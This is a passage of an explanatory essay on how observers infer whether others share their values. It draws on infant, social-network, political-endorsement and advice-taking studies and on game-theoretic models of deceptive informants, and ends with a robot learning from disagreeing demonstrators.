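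Infants' own tastes may also affect how they respond to help and harm. In one experiment, researchers let 9- and 14-month-olds choose between graham crackers and green beans, then showed them two rabbit puppets, one that liked the food the infant had chosen and one that liked the other food. One of the rabbits later dropped a ball, and one dog puppet returned it while another ran off with it. When the rabbit shared the infant's taste, 75% of the 9-month-olds and all eight 14-month-olds reached for the dog that returned the ball. When the rabbit did not, 81% of the 9-month-olds and all eight of the other 14-month-olds reached for the dog that took it.

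In a second experiment, infants chose between one of these dogs and a neutral puppet. When the rabbit had different tastes from the infants, 15 of 16 fourteen-month-olds preferred the thief to the neutral puppet, and 13 of 16 preferred the neutral puppet to the helper. Nine-month-olds did not show this pattern. The older infants may have treated the thief as an enemy's enemy, or may have liked seeing the rabbit lose its ball. Neither dog ate anything, so the infants had no good reason to think the thief shared their taste in food.

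These reaching results now look much less secure, because infants don't reliably reach for helpers even in the simplest case. The original 2007 study found that infants preferred a character who helped a climber up a hill to one who hindered it. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* reports an attempt to replicate this through ManyBabies, a framework for collaboration between laboratories. Researchers in 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants and included 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, in the analysis. Only 49.34% preferred the helper, almost exactly chance. An earlier, smaller replication with 14- to 16-month-olds found that 16 of 32 reached for the helper.

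Infants may prefer helpers in some settings. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) used the dropped-ball story in an online test and found that 11-month-olds looked more at the helper than at the hinderer. They also cite meta-analyses that still find an overall preference after including failed replications. But the evidence of a preference was mixed when a puppet acted out of character on the last of five occasions, and there was no evidence of one when it did so on the first. The people infants watch in ordinary life will be at least that inconsistent.

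The failed replication weakens the claim that people begin life with a dependable preference for those who help, and with it the idea that infants already use help to choose sides. It most damages the cracker-and-bean experiments, which also relied on reaching and compared groups of only 8 or 16 infants. In the second of those experiments, the researchers excluded 28 fourteen-month-olds, mainly because they were fussy or wouldn't choose, and kept 64. The replication matters less for the work by Liberman and colleagues and by Pepe and colleagues, which measured what infants expected others to do rather than whom infants preferred. It does not affect the evidence that adults can infer helping and hindering.

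### Common friends and common enemies

Structural balance theory includes the rule that the enemy of my enemy is my friend, and Cartwright and Harary's theorem about two opposed camps depends on that rule. *Predicting Positive and Negative Links in Online Social Networks* (2010) states the theorem for the simplest case, where everyone is linked to everyone else.

We can see why it holds there by putting the diner and the diner's friends in one camp and the diner's enemies in the other. Two friends of the diner must be friends with each other, since otherwise they would be enemies with a friend in common. A friend and an enemy of the diner must be enemies for the same reason. Two enemies of the diner must be friends, because the theory doesn't allow three mutual enemies. Davis's weaker version drops only this last rule, which is why a shared enemy is good evidence when there are two types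 of people but nearly useless when there are ten.

Data from real networks support the stronger version less than they first appear to. *A Survey of Signed Network Mining in Social Media* (2015) reports that 94% of triangles (sets of three linked users) on Epinions are balanced, as are 91% on both Slashdot and Wikipedia. But most links on these sites are positive, and shuffling the positive and negative signs at random would still leave 68%, 58% and 60% of the triangles balanced, respectively. On Epinions, more than nine in ten of the balanced triangles consist of three friends, so they can't be used to test a rule about enemies.

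The rival theory, that a positive mark means "this person has higher status than I do", seems to do equally well. *Negative Link Prediction in Social Media* (2014) finds that 95% of triangles on Epinions and 93% on Slashdot fit it, although the two theories sometimes predict opposite signs. These percentages also have a high baseline, because status theory rules out only triangles in which each person ranks above the next in a circle, and links with random directions would avoid that three times out of four.

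A more informative question is how a shared friend or enemy changes the chance of a positive link between two people. The baseline should be other pairs with a contact in common, because Leskovec and colleagues found that such pairs are more likely to have a positive link whatever they think of the contact. Their counts give the following shares of positive links, with each link counted once for every triangle that contains it.

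| Links to the third person | Epinions | Slashdot | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Both positive (friend of a friend) | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| One positive, one negative (enemy of a friend) | 42% | 51% | 28% |
| Both negative (enemy of an enemy) | 78% | 69% | 87% |

A common friend multiplies the odds of a positive link between two people by 3 to 6. A common enemy multiplies them by about 1.4 on Wikipedia, but cuts them to roughly a quarter on Epinions and a fifth on Slashdot. The odds change most when one person likes the third and the other doesn't. An observer therefore has reason to be wary of a friend's enemy, and can rarely assume that an enemy's enemy is a friend. Users who give or receive unusually many negative links may account for part of this pattern.

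The marks are also weaker evidence of values than words like "friend" and "enemy" suggest. On Epinions, Leskovec and colleagues sorted cases into 16 types by the signs and directions of two users' links with a third, then checked whether the first user marked the second positively more often than usual. Status theory correctly predicted the departure from the first user's usual rate of giving positive marks in 14 types, and from the second user's usual rate of receiving them in 13. Balance theory was correct in 8 and 7. A reviewer may trust another for being good at judging cameras, so a positive mark can be evidence of competence rather than shared taste.

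One exception was that when two users had both marked a third positively, the first was more likely than usual to mark the second positively, although status theory predicts the opposite. Two people may be more likely to have common ground when they admire the same person than when the same person admires them both.

Enmity on these sites is also often one-sided. Only about 3 to 5% of links reciprocate an earlier one. On Epinions, when people responded to someone who had marked them negatively, more than two-thirds of their marks were positive. This apparently departs from balance theory, which treats hostility as mutual.

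### Help without shared values

People help for many reasons unrelated to sharing the recipient's values. Pepe and colleagues mention moral principle, obligation, favouritism towards one's own group and the hope of a favour in return. Some people also help to win the trust of whoever is watching.

Such motives, payment for example, can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose Clara is a waiter who earns 3 points for bringing Amir his curry, and everything else is as before. She now brings it with probability 0.998 if ρ is 1, 0.88 if ρ is 0 and 0.12 if ρ is −1. Seeing her bring it raises an observer's probability that she cares about Amir from 0.33 to only 0.50, whereas an observer who didn't know about the payment would raise it to 0.78. An expected repayment from Amir worth 3 points has the same effect, and so does a 3-point punishment for refusing. The evidence that she cares about him comes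 from what she gives up without compensation.

Observers need to know something about the setting as well as the act. For example, a diner who knows what a waiter's job is will not mistake good service for friendship. In the two experiments reported in *Inferring the internal structure of social collectives*, participants watched animated agents interact and then grouped them by role or type. Their answers supported a model that combines general statistical learning with knowledge about particular social contexts.

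Allies of convenience are harder to recognise, because they do work towards the same result. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) models how observers identify alliances. Each agent either maximises its own reward, given what it expects others to do, or plans as part of a team that maximises its members' total reward. The model can also combine these, so that two agents cooperate to compete with a third. The observer calculates how probable each agent's moves would be under each arrangement, then uses Bayes' rule to infer how probable each arrangement is.

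The researchers compared the model's judgements with those of 37 people, who watched nine scenes with three hunters, two stags and two hares and rated whether each pair of hunters was cooperating. A hunter could catch a hare alone for 1 point. A stag was worth 20 points, split among the hunters who caught it, but at least two had to reach it at the same moment. Both the participants and the model often recognised a team after a single move, and both revised their judgements when a hunter who had seemed to be closing in on a stag turned aside for a hare.

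The model's predictions of the hunters' next moves also correlated with people's at more than 0.7, and a model without team planning did worse. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that teammates in these scenes always had to converge on the same place, so a simple rule based on who was approaching whom might also work.

Knowing who is on a team doesn't reveal why they joined it. Two hunters who catch a stag together get 10 points each, while a hunter who goes alone is certain to catch a hare worth 1 point. A selfish hunter should therefore join the stag hunt whenever its chance of success is above 1 in 10, and a devoted friend would join too. The two would behave differently only when cooperating no longer benefited the selfish hunter, for instance if it meant giving up a hare so that someone else could eat.

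Even proof of sincere friendship may be only weak evidence of shared taste. Suppose half of all people share Amir's taste in food, and that 40% of those who share it are his friends, compared with 30% of those who don't. Learning for certain that Clara is his friend then raises the probability that she shares his taste from 0.50 to 0.57. If the diner knows that Amir prefers curry to lamb, seeing Clara choose curry over lamb once would raise it to 0.90. Further acts of kindness can make the diner more confident of the friendship, but they can't raise the probability of shared taste above 0.57 unless they reveal something besides friendship.

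Hostility can mislead in the other direction, because people who want the same scarce thing have a reason to fight over it. The two guests competing for the last slice of cake, for example, might each develop a negative ρ for the other, but a third guest who also loves cake could learn where to find it by following either of them.

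## Where does a judgement of shared values stop carrying over?

Suppose the diner has watched Amir order for months and is 90% sure that the two of them like the same main courses. Amir now recommends a dessert, a candidate for mayor and a dentist. Whether to trust him about dessert or the mayor depends on how closely those preferences go with preferences for main courses. If p is the probability that Amir shares the diner's taste in main courses, then

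P(aligned on the new choice) = p × q + (1 − p) × r,

where q is the chance that two people who agree about main courses also agree about the new choice, and r is the chance that two people who disagree about main courses agree about it. For desserts, q might be 0.8 and r 0.3, which gives 0.75. For mayors both might be 0.5, and then the answer is 0.5 however sure the diner is about main courses. The participants who followed an aligned agent to gems of unknown value were betting that q was larger than r.

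Almost everyone wants the same thing from a dentist, so Amir's values hardly matter here. The diner only needs to know whether Amir can tell a good dentist from a bad one.

### Shared politics and unrelated skill

People seem to find it hard to judge someone's competence separately from their values. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) had American adults sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps" and answer yes or no to political statements. After each answer, participants saw the answer of one of four supposed earlier players, which were really computer programs. Two of the players agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements, and the other two on 20%. In each pair, one player sorted 80% of the shapes correctly and the other sorted 50% correctly, which is no better than guessing. For each of 120 new shapes, participants then chose which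 of two players to hear from. They expected a bonus for doing well, so they had reason to pick the better sorter whatever its politics.

Participants also had enough evidence to find the better sorters, because they had seen each player classify 20 shapes. A player who is 80% accurate is about 47 times as likely to get exactly 16 of the 20 right as one who guesses. The table gives the results of the original experiment and a repeat with small changes. A participant with no preference would have picked each player 25% of the time. Competence ratings run from 0 to 100.

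| Player | Picked, experiment 1 | Picked, experiment 2 | Rated competence, experiment 1 | Rated competence, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same politics, accurate | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 |
| Same politics, guessing | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 |
| Opposed politics, accurate | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 |
| Opposed politics, guessing | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 |

Participants rated a player's skill at sorting shapes 9 to 13 points higher when the player shared their politics, but only 4 to 7 points higher when the player was good at the task. In both experiments, they rated a player who shared their politics but was guessing as more competent than an accurate player with opposing politics. They also picked the guesser more often, but that difference was statistically significant only in the first experiment (p = 0.038, against 0.11 in the second). This is good evidence that political agreement distorts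 people's judgement of an unrelated skill, and weaker evidence that it makes them choose someone who is guessing over an expert.

The results also come only from people who had noticed the political agreement. Before the second part, the researchers asked participants twelve times which of two players was "more similar to you". They kept only those who got at least eleven right, which left 97 of 154 in the first experiment and 101 of 186 in the second. Those questions may have drawn participants' attention to politics.

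Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, ran a larger test of a related effect. In their study, 3,206 Democrats and Republicans rated the accuracy of non-political headlines, such as one about the keto diet. Each participant then saw a rating from a Trump voter or a Biden voter and rated the headline again. The rating they saw always matched the average of three professional fact-checkers, so the best policy was to adopt it. With one cent at stake, Democrats moved 69% less towards the rating when it came from a Trump voter. Republicans showed no detectable difference.

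Democrats seem to have been sincerely mistaken in thinking their own side was better at the task. The two sides were about equally good, and offering $10 for an accurate answer did not change Democrats' belief. Raising the stakes to $10 also made no detectable difference to the gap. If Democrats had known the advice was good but disliked taking it from a Republican, a larger reward should have changed their behaviour.

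Evidence can change such a belief. When Zhang and Rand told participants that the other party had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons, participants' beliefs shifted by about 19 percentage points in that party's favour. Zhang and Rand did not test whether participants then took more of that party's advice. Participants in the blap experiments also saw how well each player did, but only one shape at a time, mixed in with political statements. A separate count of how often each player was right about shapes might have helped them.

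The most useful cases for such a count are disagreements between the observer and the other person where the outcome showed who was right. Marks and colleagues describe earlier research in which people judged financial assets and watched others do the same. Participants gave others plenty of credit for correct judgements that matched their own and hardly any for those that didn't.

Disagreement may spread to new subjects more readily than agreement. Bonomi (2024), in *Disagreement Spillovers*, found that adding a social policy to an economic message made people who opposed the policy more likely to reject the economic message, but did not make people who supported the policy more likely to accept it. Bonomi takes this as a departure from Bayes' rule. Under that rule, if disagreement lowers trust in a speaker, agreement must raise it, because the two possible results have to average out to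 the trust the listener started with. The rise can be small if the listener expected to agree, but it can't be zero.

### Endorsements from groups that people misread

A voter who relies on an endorsement has to judge whether the group shares the voter's views and whether the candidate shares the group's. The arithmetic is the same as for Amir and Clara. Suppose an issue has two sides, and the candidates a group endorses take its side 90% of the time. If g is the probability that the group is on the voter's side, an endorsed candidate is on the voter's side with probability 0.9g + 0.1(1 − g). If the voter knows that the group is on the other side, this probability is 0.1, so the endorsement is as informative as one from a group that agrees with the voter. If the voter has no idea which side the group is on, g is 0.5 and the probability is also 0.5, so the voter learns nothing from the endorsement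 about whether the candidate agrees with them.

Political scientists long regarded endorsements as a dependable shortcut for voters who know little about politics. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed Californians voting on five complicated insurance reform measures and found that badly informed voters who had the right shortcuts voted much like well-informed ones. It is fairly easy to guess what an insurance company wants from an insurance law, but critics objected that uninformed voters often won't know what a group stands for.

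Arceneaux and Kolodny (2009), in *Educating the Least Informed*, addressed this dispute with a field experiment in two Pennsylvania statehouse races. A well-known liberal group that had endorsed the Democratic candidates sent canvassers to voters' homes, including those of some Republicans. Republican voters treated the endorsement as a reason not to support the candidates, as they should under the formula. However, these voters heard from the group itself during a campaign, which may have made its politics easier to recognise.

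Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz (2023), in *Heuristic Projection*, tested how people interpret a group's name with less help. They asked 3,178 Americans each to place two interest groups, drawn from 45 of the best funded, on a scale from liberal to conservative. About 40% of the answers were "don't know". People called liberal groups liberal only about 10 percentage points more often than they called conservative groups liberal. When liberals, moderates and conservatives did place a group, they most often put it in their own category. Liberals were more likely to call a conservative group liberal or moderate than conservative.

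The researchers then showed people a real group's score, out of 100, for their own member of Congress. They ran this study with 3,958 people in 2018 and repeated it with 3,892 in 2020, after registering their predictions. People who saw no score guessed 68% of their representative's votes correctly. Seeing a relevant score lowered that figure by 0.3 percentage points in 2018 and raised it by 1.7 in 2020. A single gay-rights group, the Human Rights Campaign, accounted for almost all of the increase.

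The scores changed what people thought of their representative. In the original study, people who saw a high score thought their representative had voted as they would have on 0.36 more bills, out of eight or nine, than people who saw a low score did. In the repeat, a high score raised support for the representative by 0.15 standard deviations, about a seventh of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. A high score raised people's support even when it came from a group on the opposite side of the issue from them. People who answered every question on a political knowledge test showed much the same pattern.

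When people don't know what a group stands for, they act as if it agrees with them, which Broockman and colleagues call heuristic projection. In the formula, a voter who mistakenly sets g at 0.8 for an opposing group will give its endorsed candidate a 0.74 chance of being on the voter's side when the true chance is 0.1, a worse estimate than if the voter had ignored the endorsement.

The placements are direct evidence of projection, but the effect of the scores may have another explanation. Broockman and colleagues acknowledge that people may feel that 100 out of 100 sounds good without considering who gave the score. This could explain the rise in support, and perhaps also why people credited their representative with more votes they liked. Indifference to policy is not a good explanation, because people's support changed a great deal when the researchers, for another project, told them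 how their representative had voted.

Voters can discover that they have misread a group's label by learning where the group stands on one issue they care about. Broockman and colleagues cite experiments in which people interpreted an endorsement correctly once they had information about the group. They leave open how often projection misleads voters outside surveys, since a real campaign may give voters the same information.

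Even someone who reads a label correctly can misjudge an individual who doesn't fit it. *Heuristics Behaving Badly* (Dancey and Sheagley, 2013) used a 2006 survey to examine what people knew about their senators' positions in seven prominent votes. The politically interested were the most likely to know a senator's position when the senator voted with the party, and the most likely to get it wrong when the senator didn't. They had learned what the party label usually meant and applied it to the exceptions too, an error that only the senator's own record would have corrected.

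### Reading one's own tastes into another person

People also project their preferences onto individuals, and can keep doing so while watching them choose. In *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* (Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), 31 hungry participants first showed which snacks they preferred, then had to learn which snack a partner had chosen from each of 20 pairs. Each pair came up 30 times. After every guess, a box indicated the partner's choice and was correct 80% of the time. Participants made more mistakes on pairs where the partner's taste differed from their own, even in the last ten rounds, when their overall performance had stopped improving.

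A second group of 30 did the same task without knowing that the answers were anyone's choices, and made the same kind of mistake. So the error doesn't seem to come only from believing that other people are like oneself. Liking a snack also makes it easier to pick as the answer.

The researchers' best model separates two effects of participants' own tastes. Participants used their tastes to form a starting guess about the partner, which evidence gradually replaced. This guess is a Bayesian prior and can be perfectly reasonable. Their tastes also biased each response, so that their mistakes tended towards their own favourite, and more evidence didn't remove this bias.

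Whether it helps to assume that a stranger shares one's tastes depends on how typical those tastes are. On average, about 70% of participants preferred the more popular snack in a pair. If exactly 70% did so for every pair, two random people would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so predicting a stranger's choice from one's own would, on average, be more accurate than a coin toss. But someone who prefers the less popular snack would be right only 30% of the time this way. Always predicting the more popular snack would be right 70% of the time. Participants who knew they were predicting a person seem to have used popularity as well as their own taste, and their first guesses were more accurate than those of the group who didn't know.

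Tarantola and colleagues simulated learners with and without these influences. Using one's own taste as a prior raised accuracy by up to 7.2 percentage points on the first guess and by almost nothing at the end. Over the whole task, a learner with both the prior and the tilt, at about the strength people showed, beat a neutral learner by 0.69 points. When they replaced the partners' preferences with random ones, the same learner did worse than the neutral one. People projected their own tastes with close to the best possible strength if there was between a 5% and a 37% chance that those tastes were irrelevant.

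The experiment was about predicting someone's choices, but projection can also push an observer over the threshold for copying them. On the four-dish menu, where that threshold was 3/8, a diner from a 30% minority should not copy a random stranger's order. If the same diner assumes that most people share their tastes, they will copy anyone. A choice where the diner knows their taste is unusual will expose the mistake, because their taste and popular taste predict different orders.

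### Agreement that someone copied

When two people recommend the same thing, an observer can easily count one opinion twice. *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* (Fränken, Valentin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two colleagues who recommend a new coffee shop, though only one has been there and the other is repeating what the first said. The second recommendation then adds almost no information.

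In their experiments, participants had to work out whether they were on a planet where two-thirds of the fish were blue or one where two-thirds were red. Over ten rounds, they occasionally caught a fish and saw the judgements of two other players, B and C, but not those players' catches. In the first experiment, B and C were programs that gave the same judgements to every participant, with B leaning towards blue and C towards red. The researchers varied what they told participants: that C could see B's judgements, that B could see C's, or nothing about whether either could see the other's.

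If C has seen B lean towards blue and still leans towards red, C has probably caught several red fish. Participants who knew that C could see B should therefore have settled on the red planet, but only 34% of them did. They did lean towards red more than the other participants on average, which suggests that some took the connection into account. Across all 146 participants, a model that treats every judgement as independent best predicted 48% of people, and one that corrects for who has seen whom best predicted 24%. (Both models allowed for people's tendency to stick to their previous answer.)

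In a second experiment with real people in all three roles, only 21 people had to deal with connected sources. The uncorrected model best predicted about 13 of them (62%), and the corrected model about 2 (10%). People seem able to detect a connection even when they don't correct for it. In another experiment, *Know your network*, most adults correctly identified simple patterns of who was influencing whom, but still combined the judgements as if the pattern made no difference.

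These experiments were about facts, but an observer who uses agreement as evidence of values faces the same problem. Suppose the diner thinks there is a 30% chance that Clara always copies Amir's order. Otherwise, as before, two people of the same type match 82% of the time, and two people of different types match 18% of the time. Two matches then raise the probability that Clara is of Amir's type from 0.50 to only 0.70, compared with 0.95 if copying were impossible.

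More matches then lower the probability that Clara shares Amir's taste. After ten in a row it has fallen to 0.57, because someone who merely shared his taste would probably have ordered something different at least once, whereas a habitual copier never would. Nine matches and one mismatch would rule out habitual copying and leave the diner almost certain that Clara shares his taste. The diner could also check for copying by watching what she orders when she sits down before Amir arrives.

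Copying may still be weak evidence of shared taste if Clara could choose whom to copy and knows Amir well. But it is then evidence that she thinks Amir shares her taste, and she may have made any of the mistakes described above.

### Tastes and circumstances that change

All the evidence an observer has about a demonstrator comes from the past. Suppose there are two types of diner, and each person has a 10% chance of switching type each year. If a diner was 90% sure last year that Amir was of their own type, and only Amir can have switched, they should now be 82% sure. A year without contact weakens the evidence as much as adding another 90% link to the chain from Amir to Clara.

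The diner's own taste can change as well. If it changes at the same rate, the probability falls to 0.76 after one year and 0.66 after two. Both are high enough for the ordinary four-dish menu, but the menu that could make the diner ill had a threshold of 3/4, so the judgement lasts only a year there. One recent choice that both of them care about is better evidence here than a long record of old ones. None of the experiments in this section tested whether people discount old agreement in this way. Tarantola and colleagues note that their task kept the partner's preferences fixed, and that the balance of advantage might differ where values change over time.

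The demonstrator's choices can also stop being a good guide even when nobody's tastes have changed. Tarantola and colleagues give the example of an animal that learns to follow a certain birdsong because it hears the song wherever there are berries. This works well in the forest, but on the prairie the song may not lead to berries, and the animal loses time it could have spent foraging elsewhere.

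Shared taste can also become a problem when something is scarce, as with the last slice of cake. Suppose Amir finds a stall that makes 30 dumplings a day, and he and everyone who copies him split them equally. With one copier, each gets 15. If an untried stall would yield 5 on average, copying Amir is worthwhile for the first four people. A fifth would do equally well at an untried stall, and a sixth would do better there.

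*Increased initial task difficulty drives social foragers to develop sub-optimal conformity* describes an experiment in which sparrows searched for seeds in wells marked with one of two cues. An unopened well with either cue had a 50% chance of holding seven seeds. The sparrows kept preferring the cue they had seen demonstrated, even though competitors quickly emptied the wells with that cue.

One possible explanation is that the birds noticed they were finding less food and gave more weight to what they had seen others do. Another is that they learned mainly from the wells they opened themselves. Those wells gave equal rewards whichever cue they had, so the birds would have ignored the wells others had already emptied when judging the demonstrated cue. An observer can avoid this mistake by counting every trip, including those where someone else had already taken the reward.

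## What if the demonstrator gains by seeming to share your values?

So far, the people the diner watched have ordered what they would have ordered alone. But some demonstrators, such as a waiter on commission or a rival who would enjoy seeing the diner eat badly, may gain by seeming to share the diner's tastes. They might order curry just to give that impression.

A demonstrator's choices are weaker evidence of their values if they gain by seeming to share yours. A stranger's choice of curry over lamb was good evidence of alignment because misaligned strangers rarely made it. If misaligned strangers order curry as often as aligned ones when the diner is watching, the order doesn't help the diner tell them apart.

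### Friends, enemies and stakes

In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Sobel modelled an observer deciding whether to trust an informant with uncertain motives. The informant is either a friend, who wants what the observer wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy does best by giving accurate information while the stakes are low, to earn trust, and then misleading the observer once the stakes are high.

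Suppose an informant advises the diner twice, first about a snack and then about a banquet. The diner gains 1 point for following good advice about the snack and 10 for following good advice about the banquet, loses the same amounts for following bad advice, and gets 0 for ignoring advice. The diner should therefore follow any advice that is more likely to be good than bad. An informant who is a friend gets the same reward as the diner, and an enemy gets the negative of that reward.

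Suppose also that the diner initially thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the informant is a friend. An enemy who gives bad advice about the snack gains 1 point, but the diner then knows he is an enemy and ignores him at the banquet. An enemy who gives good advice about the snack loses 1 point and can then gain 10 at the banquet, for a total of 9. Friends and enemies therefore both give good advice in the first round, and

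P(friend | good advice) = (1 × 0.6) / (1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4) = 0.6.

The diner has learned nothing about the informant's motives, so the informant's good record gives him no further reason to follow the advice about the banquet. The advice is still worth following, because 0.6 is more than 1/2. A diner who wrongly assumed that enemies give bad advice half the time would raise the probability that the informant is a friend to 0.75. Sobel notes in a paper on lying that deception does not require lying, and here an enemy would have misled such a diner with accurate advice.

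A more suspicious diner can learn something from a good record. Suppose the diner starts with a probability of 0.3 that the adviser is a friend. If all enemies gave good advice about the snack, the diner would still ignore them at the banquet, and they would have lost a point without gaining anything. If they all gave bad advice, good advice would prove friendship, and any enemy could gain by giving it. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone, enemies give good advice about the snack with probability 3/7. Good advice then raises the diner's probability to 0.5, and the diner follows the advice about the banquet one time in five.

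The order of the stakes also matters. If the banquet came first, an enemy would give bad advice at once, because 10 points now are worth more to him than 1 later. Good advice would then prove the adviser was a friend, but only after the diner had risked 10 points.

Raising the stakes slowly is safer. An enemy who waits a round loses the chance to make the diner lose the current stake and also helps the diner win it, so waiting benefits the enemy only if the next stake is more than double the current one. Suppose the diner can split the banquet into ten courses worth 1 point each and see how each piece of advice turns out before taking the next. An enemy will then give bad advice about the snack, and the diner will lose 1 point and stop listening. If there is a 0.6 chance that the adviser is a friend, the diner's expected total rises from 3 points to 6.2. This protection depends on the enemy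 disliking the diner's success. A salesman who loses nothing by giving good advice will wait for the biggest sale, however slowly the stakes rise.

An enemy's good behaviour still benefits the observer while it lasts, since the advice about the snack was good. Sobel uses the value of a reputation to explain why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. An observer who only wants good advice today may not need to know the informant's motives, as long as the informant has more to gain from being trusted tomorrow than from deceiving the observer today.

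### Claims and costly choices

An informant could also tell the diner that they have the same tastes. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not in itself leave the sender worse off. Sobel (2007) explains in the survey *Signaling Games* that cheap talk conveys nothing when every type of sender wants the same response. Friends and enemies both want the diner's trust, so both will claim to be friends.

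Cheap talk can be useful when interests partly overlap. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows something the receiver needs to know. Under their assumptions, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

For example, suppose the right amount for a table to spend is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. The waiter knows the amount but would like the table to spend £10 more. If the diners believed exact figures, he would add £10 to each one. But they can believe him if he only recommends either a "small" meal, meaning that the right amount is below £30, or a "large" one. They then spend £15 or £65, the middle of each range. When the right amount is £30, the waiter would like them to spend £40, which is equally far from £15 and £65. Below £30 he prefers that they spend £15, and above it £65, so he has no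 reason to misstate the range.

If the waiter wanted them to spend only £5 extra, he could credibly distinguish three ranges. If he wanted £25 extra or more, he could tell them nothing useful. Sobel and Crawford prove more generally that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the most informative equilibrium. A slight difference in values therefore makes an informant's advice vaguer but not worthless. But there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message, even when the two want exactly the same thing.

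Choices can be more informative than claims if they are harder for misaligned people to make than for aligned ones. Sobel's survey gives Spence's example of workers who get a degree to show employers that they are able. This works if studying is so much easier for able workers that others don't find the same degree worthwhile. The result is a separating equilibrium, in which different types send different signals and the observer can tell them apart. If all types send the same signal, as with the advice about the snack, they are in a pooling equilibrium and the observer learns nothing.

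Suppose a lamb lover loses 4 points each time they eat curry, a curry lover loses nothing, and the diner's trust is worth 10 points to either. If the diner trusts anyone who orders curry twice, a lamb lover will give up 8 points to gain 10. If the diner requires three orders, a lamb lover would lose 12 points, so only curry lovers will order all three. Two matching orders were enough for a probability of 0.99 when demonstrators weren't trying to win the diner's trust, but here they may be worthless as evidence. An expensive gift would be worse evidence than the curry, because a friend and an enemy would pay the same for it, and the enemy may have more to gain.

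Competence is harder to fake than shared values. In another of Sobel's examples, a pianist can prove by playing that she meets a certain standard, although she may not be able to prove that she can't play better. A poor pianist can't give the same performance, whereas someone who prefers lamb can easily order curry.

### Following an adviser whose incentives change

In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (2014), Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues studied how people respond to an adviser who has reason to help them at some times but not at others. They paired 32 men, with one player and one adviser in each pair. In each of 192 rounds, the player guessed whether a lottery would come up blue or green. A pie chart showed him the true odds, which favoured one colour by 55:45, 65:35 or 75:25. The adviser received a tip about the result that was right 80% of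 the time, then held up a blue or green card.

Players gained a point for each correct guess and lost one for each error. They earned a bonus for finishing above 65 points and a larger one above 115. Advisers earned their largest bonus if the player finished between 35 and 50 points, and a smaller one if he finished between 95 and 110. An adviser therefore had reason to help until the player reached 35 points and then to mislead him. If the player got past 50 anyway, the adviser had reason to help again until he reached 95. Players knew that the adviser had incentives of his own that might change, but not what they were.

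The researchers compared 12 models of how players used the advice. The simplest learning rule among them was

new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest result − old estimate).

The estimate is the probability that the advice is right, and the result is 1 if the latest advice was right and 0 otherwise. For example, one piece of bad advice lowers an estimate of 0.9 to 0.72 if α is 0.2, and to 0.45 if α is 0.5. A low α is better for a steady adviser, because even an honest one sometimes gets bad information, but a high α is better for an adviser who has just changed sides.

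In the model that fitted best, players also estimated how changeable the adviser's intentions were. When he seemed more changeable, they gave more weight to recent results and acted less consistently on their beliefs about his advice. The probability that this model described a randomly chosen player was 0.78, and no other model exceeded 0.05. Its estimates predicted whether players called the adviser helpful, uninformative or misleading when asked during the game.

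Players were right 73% of the time. On average, they gave the advice a weight of 39% and the pie chart 61%, although the advice was right in 74% of rounds and the colour favoured by the chart should have come up in only about 65%. Some caution was reasonable, since an adviser could have freely misled a player who always followed his advice.

Four advisers said they had tried to help throughout, and their advice was right 85% of the time. Nine changed their behaviour with their incentives and were right 74% of the time. The other three tried to confuse the player from the start and were right 56% of the time. Only these three earned the largest bonus, so winning trust and then betraying it was not the most profitable strategy here. This is probably because each round was worth only one point and players saw every result, so they could notice a betrayal before they had lost many points. In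 Sobel's model, a single betrayal at the banquet is enough for the strategy to succeed.

The experiment is better evidence that people track changes in an adviser's reliability than that they track his intentions. In a control task, blindfolded advisers drew cards from decks that were right either 80% or 20% of the time, so the advice reflected no intentions. Models that tracked changeability again did best. Players gave this advice less weight (28%) and were right less often (64%), which Diaconescu and colleagues take as a sign that people rely more on deliberate advice. But players also had to learn to bet against some of the decks, so the two tasks differed in more than intention.

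Mistakes by the adviser also make betrayal harder to recognise. In a later version of the task, described in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, participants knew that bad advice could come from either an error or a different incentive. Suppose an honest adviser is wrong 20% of the time, a hostile one is wrong 80% of the time, and the player is 90% sure that his adviser is honest. After one piece of bad advice, he should still be 69% sure, but after a second he should be only 36% sure.

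A player who knew which scores paid the adviser could have expected the change at 35 points. Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, tested how much such knowledge helps. Judges who observed a speaker's behaviour and also knew the speaker's incentives told lies from truths almost perfectly. The speakers' behaviour did not give them away, so the judges succeeded because they knew the incentives. The researchers had designed an incentive that predicted lying, and real motives rarely predict it so well. Still, a diner may learn more from finding out that the waiter earns a commission on the lobster than from studying his face.

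### Demonstrations meant to steer the learner

Demonstrators can also mislead a learner without being hostile to it. If a learner will act on behalf of several people who want different things, each has a reason to exaggerate. *Learning from Disagreeing Demonstrators* (da Silva, 2009) gives the example of a couple teaching a robot to drive their children to school, one of whom drives aggressively and the other too passively.

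In da Silva's proposal, each parent demonstrates the drive, and the robot combines the two styles. The parents then criticise the robot's attempts, and the robot weights each parent's criticism by that parent's reputation score. To keep parents from simply praising their own style, the score rises when following a criticism improves the next drive and falls when it makes the drive worse. A drive counts as improved if it has fewer crashes or takes less time and neither measure gets worse, since both parents agree that crashes and delays are bad.

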